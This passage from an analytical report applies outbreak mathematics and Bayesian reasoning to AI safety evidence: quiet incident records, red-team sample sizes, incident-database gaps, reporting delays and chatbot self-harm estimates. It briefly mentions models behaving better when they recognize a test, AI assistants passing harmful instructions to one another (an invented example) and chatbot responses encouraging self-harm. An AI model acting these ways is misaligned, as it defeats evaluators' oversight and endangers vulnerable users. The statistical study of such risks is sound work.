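| 1.01 | 151 | about 1,660 |

At the same R, very uneven spread raises the required number of introductions more than tenfold. The number is 149 for a p_e of 0.98, the highest value in Wick's table, and 332 for the p_e of 0.991 in Wick's later example. At Wick's rate of one introduction every three days, 332 introductions take about two years and nine months.

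Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, use much the same formula to calculate how many people must be infected at once before a large outbreak is nearly certain. If people do not differ in how readily they infect others, the number is −ln(c)/ln(R0), where c is the chance of extinction we are willing to accept. The same mathematics applies because each infected person starts a separate chain, whether they all fall ill together or one after another. With an R0 of 1.5 and a c of 5%, the formula gives 8. This is higher than the 4 in the table because their model lets infectious periods vary, which already makes spread somewhat uneven. They find that spread as uneven as that of SARS, with a k of 0.16, raises the number about fourfold.

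p_e can be as high as 0.98. Enright, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students*, studied 72 universities in autumn 2020. They estimated how many students had arrived with COVID-19 and fitted the formula 1 − p_e^n to the share of universities that had a large outbreak. If a large outbreak meant at least 200 cases, p_e was 0.958, and the required number of introductions would be 70. If it meant at least 400 cases, p_e was 0.979, and the required number would be 142. Anyone who sets a requirement therefore has to say how big a cluster must be to count as a take-off. Enright and colleagues warn against taking the exact values literally, partly because they had to estimate the number of infected arrivals from infection rates in students' home regions.

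Murall, Fournier and colleagues (2021), in *A small number of early introductions seeded widespread transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, used virus genomes to trace the first wave in Québec. Of about 600 introductions, 7 to 12 led to 50 or more sequenced cases, which puts q between 1% and 2%. But those 7 to 12 were among fewer than 100 introductions during the spring school holiday, before Québec ordered returning travelers to quarantine, so q for the holiday introductions was at least 7%. A single value of q can therefore average over periods of high and low risk.

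Measles shows why the number of introductions matters more than the size of any one outbreak. An outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in December 2014 reached 131 cases. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* estimates R at 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.04 if k is 0.27. If k is 0.05, meaning spread is more uneven, the interval widens to 0.34 to 1.71, so one finished outbreak cannot rule out an R well above one.

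*Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* examines far more outbreaks, 153 from 2014 to 2016, and estimates R at between 0.76 and 0.83 by three methods. As with any set of finished outbreaks, their sizes would also fit a second R above one. With a k of 0.27, the second R corresponding to 0.79 is about 1.28, at which 90% of introductions die out. If even half of the 153 outbreaks began with separate introductions, the chance that all of those died out at an R of 1.28 is about 1 in 2,400. Much of the support for Iran's claim to have eliminated measles therefore comes from the number of outbreaks that ended.

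### A hazard with ten introductions a month

In an invented example, AI assistants can pass harmful instructions to one another. Introductions of these instructions occur at random, ten a month on average, and each has a 2% chance of taking off if the hazard is uncontained. The take-off rate θ is then 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 a month, so the mean wait for a take-off is five months.

If the hazard is uncontained, the chance that nothing has taken off after t months is e^(−0.2t). After 15 months this is e^(−3), or about 0.05. A contained hazard would certainly stay quiet, so a quiet record is about 20 times as likely if the hazard is contained. The 15 months should cover only introductions whose chains have had time to end or grow large enough to notice.

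The quiet record must last three times the mean wait because quiet periods longer than the mean are common. An uncontained hazard still has a 37% chance of staying quiet for five months. Kubiak, Arinaminpathy and McLean (2010), in *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease*, make the same point about new diseases that jump from animals to people. The number of introductions before one takes hold has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so they call the timing "inherently unpredictable" even when q is known.

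To turn the 20-to-1 ratio into a probability, we need to know how likely the hazard was to be uncontained before the record began. Bayes' rule gives

odds that the hazard is uncontained = starting odds × e^(−θt)

Someone who started with even odds that the hazard is uncontained would reach a 5% probability that it is uncontained after 14.7 quiet months and a 1% probability after 23. In this example, every five quiet months divide the odds that it is uncontained by about 2.7.

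### When the take-off rate is unknown

The value of 2% for q was invented, and for real AI hazards it would be a guess. A more honest calculation treats θ as uncertain. Suppose that if the hazard is uncontained, θ follows an exponential distribution with the same mean as before, 0.2 a month. Low values are then the most likely, but values several times the mean are possible. Averaging e^(−θt) over this distribution gives

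chance of t quiet months = 1/(1 + 0.2t)

After 15 months the chance is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20. It takes 95 months, or almost eight years, to fall to 1 in 20.

The table shows how long the record must last for people with different starting beliefs.

| Starting probability that the hazard is uncontained | Months to reach 5%, θ known | Months to reach 5%, θ unknown | Months to reach 1%, θ known | Months to reach 1%, θ unknown |
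|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 5.6 | 12 | 50 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 90 | 23 | 490 |
| 90% | 25.7 | 850 | 34 | 4,450 |

Quiet months are stronger evidence against high take-off rates than against low ones. If the hazard is uncontained, its expected θ falls from 0.2 a month to 0.05 after 15 quiet months and to 0.01 after 95. The rates that remain plausible are so low that they would rarely produce an outbreak, so each further quiet month is weaker evidence of containment than the one before.

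If analysts could estimate θ with a standard deviation of half the mean, a quiet record of about 22 months would be 20 times more likely under containment than without it (using a gamma distribution for θ). An experiment that measured q could therefore shorten the wait by six years.

Some uncontained hazards would still escape notice. If θ is 0.001 a month, the mean wait is 83 years, so an analyst has to choose the smallest q worth excluding. Excluding a q of 0.02 requires a record of about 150 introductions, which take 15 months in the example. A q of 0.005 requires about 600 introductions, or five years, and a q of 0.001 requires about 3,000, or 25 years. The analyst can then conclude that q is below the chosen value, which is weaker than concluding that the hazard is contained.

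Veterinary epidemiologists make a similar choice when they try to show that a region is free from a disease. As Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of methods, proving that no animal is infected would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Investigators therefore choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection they want to detect, and calculate how likely their tests were to miss it.

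The answer can depend heavily on that choice. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* draws on 22 years of surveillance of koalas on one island. The records gave at least 95% confidence that the population was free from infection if the design prevalence was 2% and the yearly chance of a new introduction was no more than 7%. With a design prevalence of 1% or less, 22 years of records were not enough to reach that confidence.

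Showing that a take-off is unlikely soon requires a much shorter quiet record than showing that the hazard is contained. In the invented example with an unknown θ and even starting odds, the chance of a take-off within the next 12 months falls below 5% after 21 quiet months and below 1% after 64. The chance that the hazard is uncontained falls below 5% after 90 quiet months and below 1% after 490. It falls more slowly because a hazard with a very low θ is uncontained but unlikely to take off soon.

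Researchers who assess self-driving cars already make limited claims of this kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and calculates a lower limit on the chance of driving without failure over a fixed future period. As safe driving accumulates, the limit rises and the company can deploy more cars.

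### What a wrong all-clear costs

The 5% and 1% levels are conventions. A developer who relaxes too early may allow an outbreak, and one who waits too long pays for precautions that nobody needs. Let L be the cost of a wrong all-clear divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard rule from decision theory to the release of AI models, which is to go ahead once the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to L. For the invented hazard with a known θ, the required record is

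t = ln(L × starting odds)/θ

If θ is known and the odds start even, an L of 100 requires 23 quiet months and an L of 1,000 requires 35. The requirement grows slowly with L because the evidence accumulates exponentially. If θ is unknown, the same values of L require about 41 years and 416 years, so waiting is a hopeless way to justify an all-clear for a hazard whose outbreak would be catastrophic.

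Nigeria's polio program offers a practical example of a threshold. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) looked back at 23 months in which Nigeria detected no wild poliovirus. Their model gave an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus. In July 2016, Nigeria detected it again in Borno state, where it had been circulating unseen. By August 2020, when officials certified that transmission had stopped, the model's estimate had risen to 98%.

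One failure at 85% doesn't show that the model was wrong, since a 15% chance of error is considerable. Under the rule above, 85% would justify an all-clear only if a premature one were less than about six times as harmful as a delay. For polio it is probably much more harmful than that, because countries withdraw the oral vaccine based on such declarations.

An earlier study that Nightingale and colleagues cite gave a more confident estimate, a probability of more than 99% that a case would appear by the end of 2015 if the virus was still in Nigeria. No case appeared by then, although the virus was still there. The estimate was too optimistic because the study had allowed only crudely for gaps in surveillance.

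Costs can also determine when to end extra monitoring, which is a different decision from declaring a hazard contained. Meletis and colleagues describe a method that minimizes the sum of the surveillance cost and the expected cost of a missed infection. For the invented hazard, suppose that extra monitoring costs $100,000 a month and that catching a take-off early would save $10 million. Monitoring is then worth its cost as long as the chance of a take-off in the coming month is above 1%.

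If θ is known to be 0.2, that chance falls to 1% after 14.7 quiet months, when the probability that the hazard is uncontained is 5%. If θ is unknown, it falls to 1% after 15 quiet months. The probability that the hazard is uncontained is then still 20%, but its expected θ has dropped to 0.05. The developer could reasonably end the extra monitoring at about the same time in both cases, but could claim containment at the 5% level only in the first. Removing a safeguard is a separate decision because it might raise R, as it probably did in Toronto.

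### Clean test results

Developers can build a quiet record in days by red teaming a model, instead of waiting years to see whether incidents occur. In red teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful outputs, and the record is quiet if it produces none. Kaur calculates how likely an unsafe model is to pass such a test by luck. To keep that chance below 5%, testers need 299 prompts if an unsafe model gives harmful outputs 1% of the time, 2,995 if the rate is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

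Kaur compares these numbers with eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough for the 1% rate and none for the 0.1% rate. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time.

Testers need more clean prompts to distinguish an unacceptable rate from an acceptable one half as large than to distinguish it from zero. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a delay and the two rates are equally likely at the start, they need 915 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Kaur concludes that public tests can provide useful evidence about common harms, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest ones.

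These sample sizes assume independent prompts, but many prompts in real suites are variations on a few templates. By Kaur's approximation, if the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur also found that the prompts in two leading suites differ markedly from a sample of 9,089 real user queries. This difference matters less for deliberate attacks, which the sample of ordinary queries does not represent well. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better during it, the calculation is invalid.

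Skilled testers can get more evidence from each attempt. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then makes the odds of danger nine times lower. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign makes the odds only 1.5 times lower. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. The hundred prompts a tester might try in one campaign count as a single trial, because each depends on the answers to earlier ones.

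For tasks with several steps, a clean record can support very different conclusions depending on what happens after a failure. In a 2024 test, Google's Gemini 1.0 models tried a task with four milestones. Testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each milestone, and it failed every time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these results, asking how many attempts an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

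The record covers at least 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 0.00006, so an agent that loses its progress has little chance of success even after many attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of reaching four passes 1% at the 11th attempt.

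The calculation also requires the success rates from the test to be upper limits on those in real use, whatever the agent has done before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this. In their example, every attempt succeeds when a hidden condition is present and fails when it is absent. If the condition is present 10% of the time, each of two milestones has a 10% success rate, but the chance of passing both is also 10%, not 1%. A shared cause would similarly make a count of faded introductions weaker evidence.

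Neither kind of test measures R. A clean red-team result puts an upper limit on how often harm starts, but it doesn't show how many further incidents a harmful output would cause. To test for spread, developers would have to plant harmful instructions among connected agents and count how many of the resulting chains died out.

### Where the starting odds come from

These results depend on starting beliefs, which critics can call arbitrary. A developer might start at 10% and a regulator at 90%, and the developer would then accept the same quiet record years before the regulator did. When θ is known, we can publish the ratio of 20 to 1 and let readers supply their own odds. When θ is unknown, the ratio also depends on a prior, the distribution that describes what we believe about θ before seeing the record, and the choice of prior can matter more than the odds. In the invented example, raising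 the starting probability from 50% to 90% when θ is known adds 11 months to the wait for the probability to fall to 5%. Keeping even odds but treating θ as unknown adds about 75 months.

Supposedly neutral priors do not solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues tried a family of priors for the contrast agent, including several that statisticians commonly call uninformative. After the 167 clean patients, the upper 95% limit on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. With only ten clean patients, it could be as high as 24%. Each of these priors also gave the new agent an even chance of harming more than half of patients, which no radiologist would have believed. A prior that used the old agent's record gave an upper limit of 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues recommend stating openly what is known and how it led to the prior, so that others can challenge it.

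*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that conclusions from few or no failures are very sensitive to the prior. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets assessors assume less. They state only the beliefs they can justify, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below a certain level, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that strong prior confidence, if assessors can justify it, could reduce the required test driving to a feasible distance.

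Suppose a regulator applies the same approach to the invented hazard and can justify only even odds of containment. The least favorable prior then gives any uncontained hazard a θ just above zero, so the probability of containment stays at 50% however long the quiet lasts. If the regulator also decides to ignore any q below 0.005, the least favorable θ is 0.05 a month, and the probability that the hazard is uncontained with a q of at least 0.005 falls to 5% after 59 quiet months. The regulator would have to defend only two numbers, the starting odds and the smallest q that matters.

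It isn't always obvious which assumption is cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate was no more than 0.023%. Using that upper limit, which seemed cautious, made the positive result look more like an error and put the baby's estimated chance of having the disorder at only 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under an informed prior.

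*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the data, the model and the claim. For a quiet record, the cautious choice is a low q, because a hazard that rarely takes off can stay quiet for longer. A high q sounds pessimistic because it means that the hazard takes off easily, but assuming a q of 0.08 instead of 0.02 for the invented hazard would shorten the required record from 15 months to less than four.

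## Missing, late and merged incident reports

The calculations so far assume that the record is complete and up to date, but no collection of AI incidents meets that standard. Self-driving cars provide the strongest test of how much is missing, because California keeps an official record of their collisions.

### Two records of the same cars

California requires any company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days. Companies must also report their autonomous mileage every year, and the state penalizes those that don't comply. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. Over 85 months, the database had no incidents in 46, while California recorded at least one collision every month. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, and the state had as many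 as 22 collisions. (The study gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so either the dates or the total must be wrong.)

The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Slow press coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.199, which is not statistically significant. But the database has so few incidents that chance would have weakened the correlation even if journalists had picked collisions at random.

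The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's count was slightly higher in the following six months than in the six before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this increase to a spike in press coverage.

The study used 75 incidents from the database and 793 collision reports from the state of California. Even if all 75 incidents were among the reported collisions, the reporting fraction would be below 10%, and the true figure must be lower because some of the 75 happened outside the state. But news outlets tend to skip minor collisions, so the database may include a much larger share of the crashes that hurt people.

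The state's mileage data also allow a rough calculation of risk. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database gained 39 incidents while cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat, but the rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that increased use, rather than increased danger, kept the count up.

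The decline may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. The trend has a p-value of 0.274, which means that a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the rate were not changing. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles from California alone.

### Six phases and a panel of experts

Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether software could identify, from incident records alone, what stage a hazard had reached. They defined six phases, modeled on the ones health agencies use for epidemics. The table shows how many months their classification rules assigned to each phase for self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025.

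| Phase | What it means | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents without sustained growth | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely | 26 |
| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, and mild ones | 0 |

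Each phase is meant to suggest a response, from watching for early warnings to audits and enforcement. A hazard can return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working.

When the researchers applied the same rules to both records, the phases matched in 13 of the 85 months. Chance alone would have produced about 8 matches. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062. Some disagreement was inevitable because the database had 46 empty months and the state record had none. But in the other 39 months, the phases still matched only a third of the time.

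The rules also work badly with small numbers. The database averaged 0.6 self-driving car incidents a month, so a single incident put a month above average, and the two "rare" phases never appeared. A small change in one cut-off would move 26 months between "endemic, mitigated" and "endemic, unmitigated". The phases are supposed to describe harm relative to use, but mileage data covered only four years, so the rules used raw counts for the other years.

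Abraham and colleagues conclude that software should inform a panel of experts who know how people use the technology, and the panel should declare the phase. They add that the public already treats informal statements as findings. Four days after a blog post from the database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a *Guardian* headline attributed the news to a "study".

The researchers acted as the expert themselves, without using the state's data. They excluded Tesla's cars, which a human supervises, and assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. From the remaining reports they picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure after October 2023. They say this identified two of the most important shifts in California's collision record.

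This was a weak test, because the same team had analyzed the state's data. Their assumption about safety also rules out the change a regulator would most want to detect. They acknowledge that the exercise found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Expert knowledge can help explain a count, but nobody has yet shown that a panel would recognize a hazard the record had missed.

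### How an incident enters the database

Booth reports that an incident normally appears in the AI Incident Database only after a journalist has covered it and someone has submitted the coverage.

Editors also search for incidents themselves, often long after the event. Between February and April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe. The results included fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria dating to 2024. Counts for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

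The next batch, from May to July 2026, shows how large the effect can be. Atherton lists 148 new entries with the dates of the incidents. Of the 119 dated incidents among the first 122 entries, only 41 happened between May and July, while 31 happened earlier in 2026 and 47 in 2025 or before. Eight of the nine robotaxi incidents in those 122 entries happened before May, so counting entries by the date they were added would show a burst of robotaxi incidents in mid-2026 that mostly reflected an editor's research.

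One of those eight was a February 2025 collision in San Francisco in which two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed to a cyclist's injury. Abraham and colleagues' comparison ran through February 2025, but they used an October 2025 copy of the database, which did not yet have an entry for the collision.

Some of the dates are approximate. Of the 119 dated incidents, 14 fall on the first day of a month, where we would expect about four, probably because editors use the first when they know only the month or the year. Other incidents have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped label families as fraudsters. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm to families continued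 long afterwards.

### Missing reports can weaken or strengthen the evidence

For independent failures, missing reports make a clean record less reassuring. If each failure has a chance ρ of reaching the record, the upper limit from the rule of three becomes

p ≤ 3/(ρN)

If ρ is the share of harms that get reported, the upper limit on the rate is therefore 1/ρ times higher than it would be with complete reporting. If only 10% of harms get reported, a clean record of three million conversations puts the rate below one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. For the suicide-related conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated, ρ was about 3 in a million, so an empty record would have been almost no evidence that the rate was low.

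The fraction must be specific to the harm in question. A fatal crash is far more likely to reach the news than a minor collision, so the same empty record can be good evidence that there were no deaths but poor evidence that there were no minor collisions. The severity ratings that Abraham and colleagues used do little to separate the two. None of the 75 incidents has the highest rating, although people are known to have died in crashes in 2016 and 2018.

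For a hazard that spreads, missing reports can make the evidence for containment look weaker than it is, because every introduction that died out is evidence, whether or not anyone recorded it. Suppose the record for the invented hazard, in which an uncontained introduction has a 2% chance of taking off, shows 15 introductions that all died out. If the hazard were uncontained, this would happen 74% of the time, so the record is weak evidence of containment. But if those 15 are only a tenth of the introductions that died out, the real number is 150, and the chance of all 150 dying out if the hazard were uncontained is about 5%.

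This argument works only if someone would have noticed a take-off. Let D be the chance that a take-off becomes visible in the record. If the hazard is uncontained, the chance that n introductions leave a quiet record is

(1 − qD)^n

If 150 introductions each have a 2% chance (q) of taking off, the chance of seeing no take-off is 5% if every take-off is visible, 22% if half are, and 74% if a tenth are. When only a tenth are visible, a take-off is no easier to notice than a single incident, so the unrecorded introductions add nothing to the evidence.

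A large outbreak should normally be easier to notice than one incident. Suppose a take-off produces 100 incidents and analysts would recognize it after three reports. If each incident has a 10% chance of being reported, they would almost certainly get at least three reports. If the chance is 1%, they would get that many only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, any scattered reports they received would look like ordinary introductions.

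Even these figures hold only if each incident has a separate chance of being reported. If nobody recognizes a kind of harm, all 100 incidents can go unreported for the same reason. That happened with SARS in Toronto, where doctors attributed several patients' pneumonia to other causes.

There is no single cautious value of ρ for a hazard that spreads. A low value implies that many unrecorded introductions died out, which is evidence for containment, but it also makes a take-off harder to see. It is safer to count only the recorded introductions and assume a low D.

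### Missing links and merged entries

As with MERS, missing links lower the estimate of R, even if the record includes every incident. Suppose that 40 of 100 incidents were new introductions and earlier incidents caused the other 60. Each incident then led to 0.6 others on average. If investigators find only half of the 60 links, 30 more incidents will look like new introductions, and the estimate of R will fall to 0.3.

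Missing incidents remove links too. If the record holds a random tenth of the 100 incidents, and nobody looks for the rest, a recorded incident that was caused by another has only a 10% chance of having its cause on record. The estimate of R then falls to 0.06. An uncontained hazard would also appear to have an R close to zero, because most of its incidents would seem to have started independently.

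Many AI incidents are hard to link to one another. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Coverage of a scam on Facebook may mention Meta without identifying the tool the scammers used, so a reader can't tell whether two scams have a common origin. Abraham and colleagues considered using Hawkes models to detect spread from the timing of incidents, but had too few incidents for reliable estimates. Approximate dates would make such a test even harder.

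Merging several incidents into one record also hides spread. According to Paeth and colleagues, Incident 711 covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. News reports often lack the details editors need to separate such cases. Journalists can also combine several events into one story about a disinformation campaign, and the editors may then have to record the campaign as a whole.

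Two entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026 show how much a single entry can cover. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1828 covers three events in late October, in which AI agents being tested by the company Trajectory Labs interacted with staff and the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. If one of those three events had caused the other two, the database would still count them as one incident that caused no others.

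The database's editors have also proposed a category of "variants" for incidents that share the causes and AI systems of a known incident and involve similar harms. This sensibly avoids thousands of nearly identical entries. But when a hazard spreads, later incidents are likely to resemble the first, so a count that leaves out variants could stay at one throughout an outbreak. Anyone studying spread would need to count variants too.

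Duplicates instead inflate the incident count. The OECD's monitor takes articles from the news service Event Registry and groups those about the same event. If the software fails to match two articles about one incident, it creates two entries, which can look like a small cluster. It can also match articles too readily and merge two incidents into one. Analysts should read the articles behind a cluster in the monitor before treating it as evidence of spread.

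### Late reports make recent months look quiet

Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and its reports. A few very late reports account for much of that average, and the curve the researchers fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days. Their method seems to include follow-up stories. If so, the first news of an incident would usually arrive sooner than these figures suggest. Delays also vary between hazards, and the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

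The AI Incident Database publishes a measure of delay, which its *Apps and Summaries* page describes as the gap between an incident and the publication of its first report. This leaves out the time between that report and an editor adding the incident. The San Francisco cyclist was injured at least 14 months before the database had an entry, but the measured delay would still be short if the press covered the crash quickly.

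A report can also be late because nobody noticed the incident at first. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving its AI systems and financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that months passed before the company discovered or disclosed those two. An analyst who checked the public record during those months would have found nothing about either.

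Late reports make incident counts appear to fall at the end of a series. About 48% of reports on self-driving cars appear within 15 days of an incident, 72% within 75 days and 88% within 345 days, according to the fitted curve. If a hazard caused a steady 10 incidents a month, these delays would reduce the count to about 5 for the latest month, 7 for two months earlier and 9 for a year earlier. A real rise from 10 incidents a month to 18 over the year would look almost flat. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) finds that late reports also give a false impression of falling numbers in records of cyberattacks, and that the delays differ between industries.

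The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. In the example, the latest count of 5 becomes 5/0.48, or about 10. Abraham and colleagues used this correction on the last six months of the self-driving car series. They chose six months because 95% of the observed delays were shorter, but under their fitted curve only about 82% are, so counts from earlier months may also need correcting.

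Nowcasting can't correct a count of zero, because zero divided by the share of incidents reported so far is still zero. We can instead give recent months less weight when calculating the upper limit. If use is steady and delays follow the same curve, a year with no reports counts as about nine months of complete reporting. The rule of three then gives a limit about a third higher than it would for a full year of complete reporting.

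The correction also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. That may be reasonable for press coverage, but the time an editor takes to add an incident depends on what the editor decides to research. Analysts could measure this second delay by comparing old copies of the database, which its editors offer for download, to see what share of a month's incidents had been added after three months, six months or a year. But a new search like the one in southeastern Europe could make that estimate out of date.

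### When reporting falls as harm rises

If editors have limited time, a falling reporting fraction can unintentionally hide growth in incidents. A team that can add only 100 incidents every three months will add 100 whether 1,000 or 2,000 occur, so the count measures the team's capacity.

According to Atherton's roundups, the AI Incident Database gained almost the same number of entries in two successive three-month periods up to April 2026, as it would if editors could process only a fixed number of reports. Later batches were larger, so any such limit has since risen. Limited capacity could still hold down the count for one hazard if editors concentrate on others.

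Reporting can also fall as a harm becomes routine. Atherton told TIME that present harms should not become "part of the background noise". But a falling reporting fraction is less likely to hide a fast outbreak than a slow one. If incidents double every month, the reporting fraction would have to fall to about a thousandth of its starting value within ten months to keep the count flat. A gradual decline in reporting would be enough to hide a slow rise over several years.

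### Estimating the reporting fraction

The most direct method is to compare the record with a nearly complete one, as with the California collisions. Abraham and colleagues suggest checking incident data against companies' internal records, insurance settlements and audits. But even a mandatory record has gaps. Paeth and colleagues point out that companies may not log enough to establish what happened, and that logs can be lost or deliberately destroyed.

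When no complete record exists, two incomplete ones can provide an estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose one record contains 40 incidents, another contains 100, and 20 appear in both. The first record includes 20 of the 100 incidents in the second, so its reporting fraction is about 20%, and the total is about 40/0.2, or 200. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

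The method assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on news coverage, so the assumption probably fails for them. An incident that no journalist covers will usually be missing from both. If half of all incidents never reach the news, the real total in the example is 400 and the first record's fraction is 10%. A news database and a set of hospital records would make a better pair.

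Both corrections may be impossible for a new hazard, because an empty record contains no past delays to learn from and no incidents to match with another source. Using figures from another hazard is risky, since the median delay is about 17 days for self-driving cars but one day for recent deepfakes.

An analyst in this position can still work out how complete the reporting would have to be. To show that a rate is below p after N uses with no reported harm, the fraction of harms reported must be at least 3/(pN). To claim a rate below one in 100,000 from three million conversations, a developer would need at least 10% of harms to reach the record, and the AI Incident Database captured less than 10% of collisions in California.

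## New models and growing use during the quiet period

Even a complete, up-to-date record can cover very different conditions at its start and its end, because people use AI more each month and developers keep changing the models. The calculation that the hazard with ten introductions a month needed a quiet record of 15 months assumed that nothing changed in that time.

### Counting introductions instead of months

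Suppose that introductions grow in step with use, that use triples every year, and that the rate has just reached ten a month. The past 15 months would then have contained about 82 introductions instead of 150. If the hazard is uncontained, the chance that all 82 died out is about 19%, compared with 5% for 150. Including earlier months adds little, because the hazard's whole history contains only about 109 introductions.

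If use keeps growing, the wait from here will be shorter, with the next 150 introductions arriving in a little over nine months. But growth also leaves more of the record too recent to judge. If a take-off needs three months to become visible, an analyst has to set aside 32% of the introductions in the past 15 months, compared with 20% when use is steady.

For independent failures, the same low rate also allows more incidents as use grows. A limit of one incident per million conversations allows three incidents in a year with three million conversations and nine in a year with nine million.

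New use may also differ from old use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If the harder kind grew from a tenth of a service's questions to half, the error rate would roughly double, from about 13% to 27%, with the same model. Growth can also raise R for a hazard that spreads, because the most widely read AI assistants infected the most others in the simulations. If chains of infection died out when few assistants shared files, that is only weak evidence that they would die out when many do.

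### The self-harm estimates

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare their growth. If exposure rises, they class the hazard as "mitigating" when harm per exposure falls and "escalating" when it rises. If exposure falls, they class the hazard as "receding" when harm per exposure also falls and "concentrating" when it rises. When the evidence is too poor to show the direction of either trend, they call the hazard "unclassifiable".

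In their main case, Mengesha and colleagues measured exposure as the number of conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to all US chatbot users, whose number they estimated from ChatGPT's weekly users, an 18% US share, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. Their estimate of weekly US users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, which gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

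To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They assumed this share fell twice in 2025 as OpenAI changed its default model. The table reconstructs the calculation from their inputs. The split within 2025 is approximate, so the parts add up to slightly more than their totals of 12 million and 4 million.

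| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed harmful share | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
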